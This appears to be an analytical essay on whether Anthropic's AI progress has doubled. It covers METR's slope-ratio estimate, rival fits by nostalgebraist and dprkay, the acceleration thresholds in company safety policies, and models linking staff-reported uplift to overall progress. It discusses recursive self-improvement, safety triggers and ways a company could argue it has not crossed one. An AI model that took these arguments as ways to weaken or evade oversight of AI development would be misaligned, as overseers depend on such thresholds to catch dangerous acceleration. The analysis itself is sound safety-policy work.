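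Anthropic's public scores suggest otherwise. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist broke Epoch AI's index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and overtook its rivals. Anthropic's models show no speedup that year, but their pace about doubled in late 2025 and was roughly steady before and after. If that is right, an earlier base would barely change the ratio for Anthropic's own models but would raise the ratio for all developers together. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist says, so a modest change in Anthropic's pace in 2024 could have gone unnoticed.

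### Why two doublings don't make a quadrupling

Epoch AI's ratio for the industry and METR's ratio for Anthropic are both 1.9. Multiplying them doesn't show that AI now progresses 3.6 times as fast as in 2023, even though METR's base period begins at about the point where Epoch AI's faster period begins. The ratios could be multiplied if Epoch AI's later rate were also METR's base rate, which is how economists link price indexes. But Epoch AI's later rate is for the best models from any company, and METR's base rate is for Anthropic alone.

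An invented example with two laboratories shows the error. Laboratory B starts well behind Laboratory A and overtakes it only in the last period.

| Period | A's pace (points a year) | B's pace (points a year) | Pace of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 12 | 8 (A leads) |
| Middle | 16 | 12 | 16 (A leads) |
| Late | 16 | 24 | 24 (B leads) |

Each laboratory doubled its pace once. Multiplying the two doublings gives 4, but the best model's pace only tripled. Its second speedup was 1.5 times, because B's new pace replaced A's rather than B's own earlier pace. nostalgebraist makes this argument about OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is at least consistent with it.

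Multiplying Epoch AI's 1.9 by METR's 1.4 would give 2.7, which is closer to a legitimate calculation but still mixes two indexes. Stretching a scale doesn't change a ratio of slopes, but an index with a different mix of coding, mathematics and other skills can also bend the scale, which can change the ratio. To measure how much faster progress is than in 2023, an analyst would need a single index covering the same group of companies over the whole period. Epoch AI's public index could work, since it shows Anthropic's late-2025 speedup, but it has no scores for unreleased models.

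nostalgebraist drew a conclusion about causes as well. If OpenAI's pace doubled when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, Anthropic's may have doubled for the same reason a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much. On this account, Anthropic's doubling could be a delayed change of method that will not repeat. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI accounts for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but the evidence for that judgment is mostly redacted.

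### A jump or a steeper trend

A one-time jump in capability can produce a slope ratio above 1 even if the pace is the same before and after it. Suppose that Anthropic's models improved by 13.6 points a year throughout, apart from a jump of 5.8 points with Mythos Preview in April 2026, halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. A single straight line fitted to evenly spaced models over those twelve months would rise about 22 points a year. The slope ratio would be 1.6, which is inside METR's confidence interval.

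Model size is a plausible cause of a jump. Mythos is a new tier of Claude models, larger than Opus, previously the largest. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that a company that added a larger tier after training only smaller models would see a one-time gain on the index. That would also explain why Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos, was on the old trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview to human research, but did not publish the details.

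Extra compute is a less likely explanation. The essay cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which is roughly on the long-run trend in training compute. METR's statement that compute did not grow faster is consistent with this. dprkay found this puzzling because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview was on the compute trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

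Results from newer models can distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. If there was only a jump, the fitted slope should shrink as more models arrive. In the example above, another year at the old pace would bring the ratio down from 1.6 to about 1.2. If the trend has become steeper, the ratio should stay near 1.6. By October 2026, a trend of 29 points a year should also put the models about seven points higher than a jump followed by the old slope would, a gap larger than the jump itself.

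The unreleased models that METR saw are evidence for the steeper trend. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a one-time jump at Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the ratio from 1.7, the figure in the Haiku card, to 1.9, whereas a one-time jump would have lowered it. METR concluded from the newer models that a lasting change was more plausible than a one-time jump. That conclusion rests on few models, though, and dprkay suspects that the best of them is another Mythos model.

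dprkay accepts METR's answer to the jump-only reading but prefers a jump plus a smaller change of slope. After excluding the mid-sized Sonnet models, dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos Preview and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The fit matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay's reason for adding the delay is that a better model should take time to affect its successors, since researchers have to learn to use it and the next training run takes months. A bend exactly at Mythos Preview would be too early for Mythos to have caused it, although Opus 4.5 could have.

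dprkay and METR disagree less than their ratios of 1.63 and 1.9 suggest. dprkay puts the recent slope of the Mythos line at 27 to 29 points a year, about the same as METR's 29. dprkay's ratio is lower because its base runs up to Mythos Preview and so includes Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which implies an earlier slope of about 17 points a year instead of 15.3. The two mostly agree on how fast Anthropic is moving now but disagree on when it began to speed up. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

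The measured rate also depends on the model family. Leaving out the Mythos models, dprkay found that the recent Opus models gained 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long. Opus 4.7 was about five points behind Mythos Preview in April, and Opus would close that gap in about eight months if it gained seven points a year on Mythos. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, which would make part of the Opus trend catch-up progress. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are already close to the Mythos line.

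Like Lewis, dprkay suspects the straight lines may be an artifact of benchmarks that change with the models. With error bars as large as those on METR's chart, the true scores might lie on a single line or a smooth curve, and the apparent break in late 2025 might be noise that happens to match what people expected.

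## Years of progress as a trigger in company safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy uses a ratio of 2 as a threshold, so whether the company's ratio is 1.9 or 2.1 matters much more than it otherwise would. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that pairs dangerous levels of AI capability with precautions, and each policy defines one of those levels as a pace of AI progress. The worry is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that new dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

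### What the policies require

Until early 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that Anthropic would cross the threshold if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in a single year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

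Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in overall capabilities or the productivity of researchers. These are very different thresholds. Anthropic's staff estimated in October that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, so by their estimate the company was already far past the second. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

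Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

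The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed from 16 points a year to 8, but the tools keep it at 16. The tools have doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. It added that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

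The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, which OpenAI would cross if AI produced a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept doing so for several months. The framework's example is making the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Those models score 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, so the example works out at about 85 points a year, roughly three times Anthropic's recent pace. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers only to progress that accelerates substantially from historical rates, without a multiple or dates.

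| Policy | Pace that crosses the threshold | Base | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until early 2026 | Two years of progress in one | Average of 2018 to 2024 | Stops training unless it is certain the AI would be safe |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | Twice the base | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much AI help | Gets outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delays development only in two situations |
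| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times the base, for several months | 2024 | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Tightens security and reviews the case for safety before wide use |

Anthropic changed the consequences in its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, an Anthropic insider wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

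Anthropic must now delay development after crossing the threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

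### What 1,000× is worth

The older threshold depended on an estimate of progress in a normal year. Anthropic calculated it by multiplying three yearly growth factors: about 4.2× for the hardware used in training, 2.8× for algorithms and 3× for post-training. The product is about 35×, so two years of progress in one would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded down to about 1,000×.

The first two factors came from published trends, but the post-training factor was an informal estimate. Any error in it is squared in the threshold, which covers two years of progress. If post-training added 2× a year, the threshold should have been about 550×, and if it added 5×, about 3,500×. Either figure is easy to defend, because the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated for single techniques ranged from nothing to more than 1,000×.

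The same 1,000× is worth more years if the base is lower:

| Normal year | What it includes | Years of progress in 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 35× | Hardware, algorithms and post-training | 1.9 |
| 12× | Hardware and algorithms | 2.8 |
| 8.8× | Hardware, and the 2.1× a year for algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed | 3.2 |

The first row falls short of 2 only because of rounding. In the other two rows, a company that left out post-training would have set the bar at about three years of progress in one year while describing it as two.

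The opposite mismatch is just as easy to make. Suppose a company keeps 35× as its normal year but measures the latest year by training compute and pre-training algorithms alone, because those are easier to estimate. If both had grown at twice their normal pace, the company would record growth of about 138×, convert that to only 1.4 years, and conclude that it was well below the threshold.

Version 3.4 still explains the doubling in these units. In its example, compute grows 3× and algorithms improve 3× in a baseline year, for a 9× "effective scaleup", so a doubled pace would mean about 81×. The example is an illustration, not an estimate of the real baseline, but under the old conversion of 35× a year, 81× growth is only 1.2 years of progress rather than two. If compute kept growing 3× a year, algorithms would have to supply the other 27×, which is three years of algorithmic gains at the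 baseline rate.

Anthropic also once scheduled safety testing by effective compute. In the 2024 version of its policy, it committed to a comprehensive assessment after every 4× rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. If effective compute grows 12× a year, a 4× rise takes nearly seven months, and at 8.8× it takes almost eight, so the six-month limit would usually have come first. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports every three to six months, regardless of growth in effective compute.

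### Fixed, fastest and rolling bases

Anthropic's old baseline was a fixed span of calendar years, and its new one includes the fastest sustained rate. News reports that compare a company with itself a year ago use a rolling baseline. In an invented example, a company's models improve by 10, 16 and 10 points in three successive years, before AI contributes much to its research, and then by 18, 26 and 40 points in the next three.

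| Year | Points gained | Compared with the average of years 1 to 3 | Compared with the fastest of years 1 to 3 | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 26 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 40 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The company crosses a threshold of 2 in year 5 on the fixed base, in year 6 on the fastest base, and never on the rolling base. A rolling base is therefore a poor basis for a safety threshold. A company that speeds up by 40% every year would be progressing more than five times as fast after five years, but its ratio to the previous year would still be 1.4. The company could also deliberately lower the ratio by spreading one large gain over several releases.

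A fixed base can't drift, and nobody can change it afterwards, but it becomes less relevant with age. On Epoch AI's index, measured against a base that ended in early 2024, the whole industry has made 1.9 years of progress per year ever since. Most people attribute that speedup to reasoning models, which human researchers developed with little help from AI. On that measure, Anthropic's old threshold was barely above the ordinary pace of 2025. Progress in older years is also hard to measure because capability indexes have little data from before 2023, which is one reason to state a 2018–2024 base in effective compute despite that unit's problems.

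Using the fastest sustained rate as the baseline prevents a company from appearing to speed up merely because it is compared with a slow period. This is a concern for Anthropic, since METR warned that the company's historical rate might have been unusually slow. But the fastest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If the true pace was always 15 points a year, and the company measured it over four separate stretches with a typical error of 3 points, the fastest measurement would average about 18. The company would then need 36 points a year to cross the threshold, which is 2.4 times its true earlier pace.

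This base also leaves most of the judgment to the company, because the policy doesn't define a model generation or say when AI contributions became significant. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out within about five months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, and the line it fitted from Opus 4.5 onward rose 28.8 points a year. If Anthropic counted those three models as generations without significant AI help, its base would be 28.8 points a year, and its recent pace of about 29 would not count as an acceleration. The policy's wording allows this extreme reading, though Anthropic has not proposed it.

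Outsiders would struggle to check either of the newer kinds of base, because the relevant scores include those of unreleased models, dated by when employees first used them, and the evidence on how much AI contributed is mostly redacted. Anyone can dispute a fixed base using published estimates, though these are rough.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Anthropic itself decides whether a model crosses the threshold, and its chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve the report explaining the decision. Brinsa notes that the officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders.

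The disagreement with outside reviewers began with Anthropic's report of February 2026, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the section on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. It asked Anthropic for better leading indicators of progress.

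Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The models concerned included Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Because Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, the public could not test one of the models that mattered most.

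In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, only 0.03 below 2. On Anthropic's index, with a base of about 15 points a year, that difference would be less than half a point a year. Anthropic had treated a full-point gap between Opus 4.7 and its trend line as within the margin of error.

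The same week, Anthropic's filing for its share offering stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quoted the filing, argued that on METR's evidence Anthropic had already met it. A company has legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a document, so the phrase is weaker evidence than it would be in a technical report. But under the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes *or expects* a doubled rate. If expecting to reach that rate soon is enough, the filing comes close to conceding that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

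The statements could all be accurate, because they describe different dates. The August report covered mid-July, METR's assessment described October, and the filing concerned the period after early November. If the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times that rate only in the autumn, as dprkay guesses, Anthropic was right in August and Cotra was right in November. METR's ratio of 1.9 is a yearly average, so it can't show when the pace passed 2.

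### How much a sharp cut-off can settle

METR's interval for the ratio ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve of that width, an estimate of 1.9 implies a little under a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, and an estimate of 2.1 implies a little over 60%. A small revision to the benchmarks could easily move the estimate between these values, flipping the company's official status although the evidence had barely changed. The true uncertainty is larger, since METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty.

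A company that wanted to deny having crossed the line would have several respectable replies:

- The fastest three-generation stretch was quicker than the nineteen-month average that METR used as a base. Using dprkay's earlier slope of about 17 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.7.
- The policy refers to AI progress without specifying whose. With all developers included, METR's ratio was 1.4.
- Hiring, a larger model tier or a new training method may explain the speedup. METR itself thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.
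- The benchmarks are close to saturated, so the recent slope depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

None of these replies is unreasonable, but a critic could answer each of them. The policy requires only that automation *plausibly* caused a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October easily meets that standard. METR also thought the true ratio could be nearer 3. Uncertainty about the benchmarks is as much a reason to think the threshold has been crossed as to think it hasn't.

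The result therefore depends heavily on what the company has to prove. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an upper limit of 2.8 would clearly have failed that requirement. Anthropic ran into this problem in February, when it wrote that confidently ruling out a related threshold, for automating the work of junior researchers, was getting harder and more subjective with each model. Under the current rule, the threshold has no consequences until the company concludes that it has crossed it, so the same uncertainty now favors carrying on.

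Declaring the threshold crossed would have limited consequences. The main automatic one is an outside review of any heavily redacted report, and METR had already reviewed the August report. A delay would be required only if Anthropic also had clear evidence of a lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that their precautions were better than its own. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder consequences. Measurement errors would then matter less, because misjudging whether the ratio had reached 1.5 or 2 would mean taking a modest precaution somewhat too early or too late. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, with its single threshold at 2, as the latest policy.

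## Converting faster research work into faster progress

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both estimates can be right, because people use "speedup" for at least four different quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Estimate for Anthropic in 2026 |
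|---|---|---|
| Code output | Code merged per person | 8× |
| Researcher uplift | Work a researcher gets done per day | 12×, according to staff |
| Software speedup | Pace at which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability | 2.5× to 3×, inferred from overall progress |
| Overall speedup | Pace at which the models' capability rises | About 2× |

Each quantity is only one input to the next. Writing code is part of a researcher's job, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software raises capability alongside growth in training compute. A speedup in code therefore usually shrinks on its way to a speedup in progress. Two formulas describe the later steps:

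software speedup = U^a

overall speedup = s × software speedup + (1 − s)

U is researcher uplift, a is the weight of labor relative to experiment compute (0.5 means the two matter equally), and s is the share of normal progress that comes from software. The software formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists commonly use when output depends on several inputs. Both formulas assume that compute keeps growing at its normal pace. If U is 4, a is 0.5 and s is 0.5, software improves twice as fast and overall progress is 1.5 times as fast.

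Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes several definitions of uplift in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, his response to the Mythos Preview system card. Serial uplift of 4× means AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times faster without it. Parallel uplift of 4× means AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because large teams have to coordinate. A third definition is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. U in the formula is serial uplift.

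### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra started from METR's finding that the pace of progress had doubled and worked backward to the uplift this would require. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast, by a factor Cotra put at roughly 2.5 to 3. The formula gives 2.5 if software normally supplies two-thirds of progress and 3 if it supplies half. Cotra then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

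Cotra next assumed that labor and experiment compute matter about equally. The uplift then must be the square of the software speedup, which gives 4× to 9×.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since each improvement tends to take more work than the one before. Hiring and growth in compute normally make up for this. But a company that improves its software faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to hold the new pace. Cotra estimated that after several months of faster progress, the company might need about 10× uplift, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

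The uplift needed to sustain a faster pace can grow quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose research effort, meaning labor and experiment compute combined, has to grow 1.6× a year to keep software improving at its old pace, and labor has a weight of 0.5 in that effort. A company that improves its software 2.5 times as fast needs a 6.25× uplift at the start. After four months, it has made ten months' worth of improvements, so it is six months ahead of schedule and needs √1.6, or about 1.26, times as much research effort as it otherwise would. If labor has to supply all of that increase, the uplift must be 1.6 times larger, or 10×. After a full year at the same pace, it must be about 26×.

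Cotra's upper figures attribute nearly the whole speedup to AI. If AI caused 80% of it, as METR guesses, the overall pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and software would have improved 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before. AI would then have had to multiply the pace of software progress by only 1.9 to 2.1. Squaring that gives an uplift of 3.7× to 4.6×, near the bottom of Cotra's range, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

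### How much labor counts

The weight of labor affects the answer more than any other assumption in the chain. Greenblatt's best guess in the Redwood Research post is 0.55, and he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. These are the uplifts that would double overall progress, again before allowing for harder ideas:

| Weight of labor | Software is two-thirds of normal progress | Software is half of normal progress |
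|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.55 | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 | 6.3× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 21× | 39× |

Anthropic's estimate is close to the bottom right of this table. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company reported that staff estimated an uplift of 4×, and said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40×. Greenblatt was very skeptical. He expected about 5× to be enough, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require around 8×. A company whose researchers really work 12 times faster would still be far from doubling its progress if 40× is right, but well past that point if 5× is right.

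The evidence on labor's weight is thin. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers what would happen if AI made research labor abundant. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not speed things up enormously. These answers suggest a low weight for labor. But Brinsa reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. In that case, labor was part of the constraint.

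The weight may also fall as uplift grows. Once researchers have enough ideas and code to keep every chip busy, working faster might add little. With a strict bottleneck, no uplift could double progress. Greenblatt thinks the Cobb-Douglas formula is closer to the truth than a strict bottleneck, but trusts it only for increases of less than about 30×, which excludes the 39× in the table.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

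Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked in the opposite direction in a July 2026 note, starting from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that the company's engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa describes the same multiple as code merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024. The base period matters here too, because by late 2025 each contributor was already merging 2.5 times the baseline amount. An 8× increase would therefore be larger if the base included 2025.

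Kwa's simplest model is again a Cobb-Douglas function, with coding and everything else as the two inputs:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that β was 0.5 and that AI did not help with other work, so U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

He then checked whether this depends on how easily researchers can substitute coding for other work. If they can't, they have to spend the time they save on thinking, reading and meetings. Coding falls from half their time to, say, a sixth, so code output can rise 8× only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If coding can replace most other work, they spend nearly all their time on it and need only a 4.2× gain per hour. The uplift is 2.75× in the first case and 3.07× in the second. The two are close partly by coincidence, because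 the effect of substitution nearly cancels out when code output has risen about 7.4×, which is close to 8×.

The value of β matters far more. The uplift is 1.9× if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3× if they spent 70%. It falls below 2× if they spent less than a third. Kwa says that a β of 0.5 is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but that he is quite uncertain about it and a fuller analysis should vary it.

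The quality of the code is the other weak point. Kwa considered what would happen if AI sped up routine code much more than high-stakes code, or if AI wrote more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. People might also be using AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, for example, someone redid a project's entire statistical method just for one sanity check.

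| What counts | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| All 8× of the code | 2.8× |
| As above, with other work also 1.3 times as fast | 3.2× |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.3× to 2.7× |
| As above, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.8× to 2.1× |
| Only 2.5× as much useful code | 1.6× |

The last row is based on a comment by Kwa's colleague Nate Rush. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5× than 8×, and Rush thinks the argument then fails. He finds an uplift of 2× plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Kwa, whose central estimate is about 2.5× from coding agents alone, says others at METR also disagree with him.

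The four quantities are easy to mix up, as Kwa does in his next conversion. Using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, he calculates that an uplift of 3.5× would double the speed of research and concludes that Anthropic's threshold would trigger at about that point. But the threshold concerns overall progress, part of which comes from training compute. An uplift of 3.5× would double only the speed of software progress. Greenblatt estimates that this would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and that doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of 5.3×.

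Kwa's model also provides a check on Cotra's result. With β at 0.5, an uplift of 10× requires the increase in code output multiplied by the speedup in other work to equal 100. If code output has risen 8×, researchers would have to do everything else 12.5 times faster, including thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. Even if code output had doubled again by October, they would have to do everything else about 6 times faster. An uplift of 4×, at the bottom of Cotra's range, is much easier to believe, because with an 8× rise in code output it requires other work to go only twice as fast.

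Anthropic's data suggest that work outside coding hasn't sped up that much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

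### What the developer trials found

Most estimates of uplift come from asking people, and a randomized trial has shown that their answers can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

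Newer tools are much better, and Kwa attributes the error partly to the developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps researchers now, though it is much better evidence that people can sincerely report a speedup that didn't happen.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial. With AI, their tasks took 18% less time, and those of the new recruits took 4% less. These are speedups of about 1.2× and 1.04×. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so both include no effect.

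METR considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

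The missing tasks are the ones where AI would have helped most, so the trial can't show whether the uplift was modest or large. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. This pattern is consistent with METR's explanation, but all of these figures are far below the multiples that AI company staff report. The staff use newer models and work in companies organized around AI, which could explain part of the gap, as could inflated self-reports.

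### Surveys of speed and surveys of value

Part of the inflation in reported gains may come from asking about speed rather than value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3× for speed but only 1.4× to 2× for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

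For example, a researcher spends 38 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, at the usual speed, and two hours having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken 62 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 100 hours without AI, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast. But the researcher would never have spent 62 hours on a dashboard. If the dashboard is worth about as much as four hours of ordinary work, the week was 1.05 times as valuable as a week without AI.

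Even the answers about value may be too high. METR reviewed seven respondents who had reported gains of 10× or more on at least two questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the trial results best, reported the smallest gains of any group. Also, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and two questions that should have produced nearly identical answers did not.

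Anthropic's surveys were smaller or more casual. The system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each reported a survey of fewer than 20 people. The 4× for Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll of 130 people. According to Brinsa, the 12× in October also came from Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) had already criticized the survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the framing and the limited choice of answers, and concluding that the results provided little evidence about risk. After Anthropic revised the report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* no longer objected to how the company presented the evidence, but repeated the advice to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the individual staff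 whose work is being measured. METR suspects that when they answered, Anthropic's staff were thinking of the tasks they do now, many of which they would have skipped without AI.

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question or said what it meant by productivity. He guessed that serial uplift with Mythos Preview was about 1.55×, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5× than 4×.

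Staff may also give high numbers because they have the most suitable tasks in mind. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked about tasks well suited to AI. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said that such a task now takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. A fourfold gain on suitable tasks can mean a much smaller gain overall. If those tasks filled half the week before AI and nothing else sped up, staff would get through their work 1.6 times as fast.

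### Checking the chain against the polls

The published uplifts can be converted into overall progress with the two formulas, assuming that software supplies two-thirds of normal progress and ignoring harder ideas:

| Uplift | Source | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.55 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | METR's follow-up trial, returning developers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.55× | Greenblatt's guess, Mythos Preview | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
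| 2.5× | Kwa's central estimate, coding agents only | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4× | Staff poll, Mythos Preview | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12× | Staff polls, October 2026 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Cotra noted that the 10× at the end of the chain matches the 12× staff reported surprisingly well. But the chain has enough adjustable assumptions to match many different poll results. Without the allowance for harder ideas, 12× corresponds to exactly doubled progress if labor's weight is about 0.37. With a large enough allowance, 12× also fits a weight of 0.5. If staff had said 5×, a weight of 0.55 would have fit almost perfectly.

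This creates a risk of circular reasoning. An analyst who is unsure of labor's weight might choose the value that makes the chain agree with the polls, then cite the agreement as evidence that the polls are accurate. Cotra didn't derive the weight this way, but "equally important" is a simplification rather than a measurement, so the match is only weak evidence that either number is right.

The two ends of the chain may not be independent either. METR calculated its slope ratio from benchmark scores, but it attributed most of the acceleration to AI after an investigation that included interviews with Anthropic's researchers. If those researchers overestimate how much AI helps them, the error could affect both the polls and the share of the doubling that METR attributed to AI. Staff might also raise their estimates of their own uplift because they know the company's models are improving faster.

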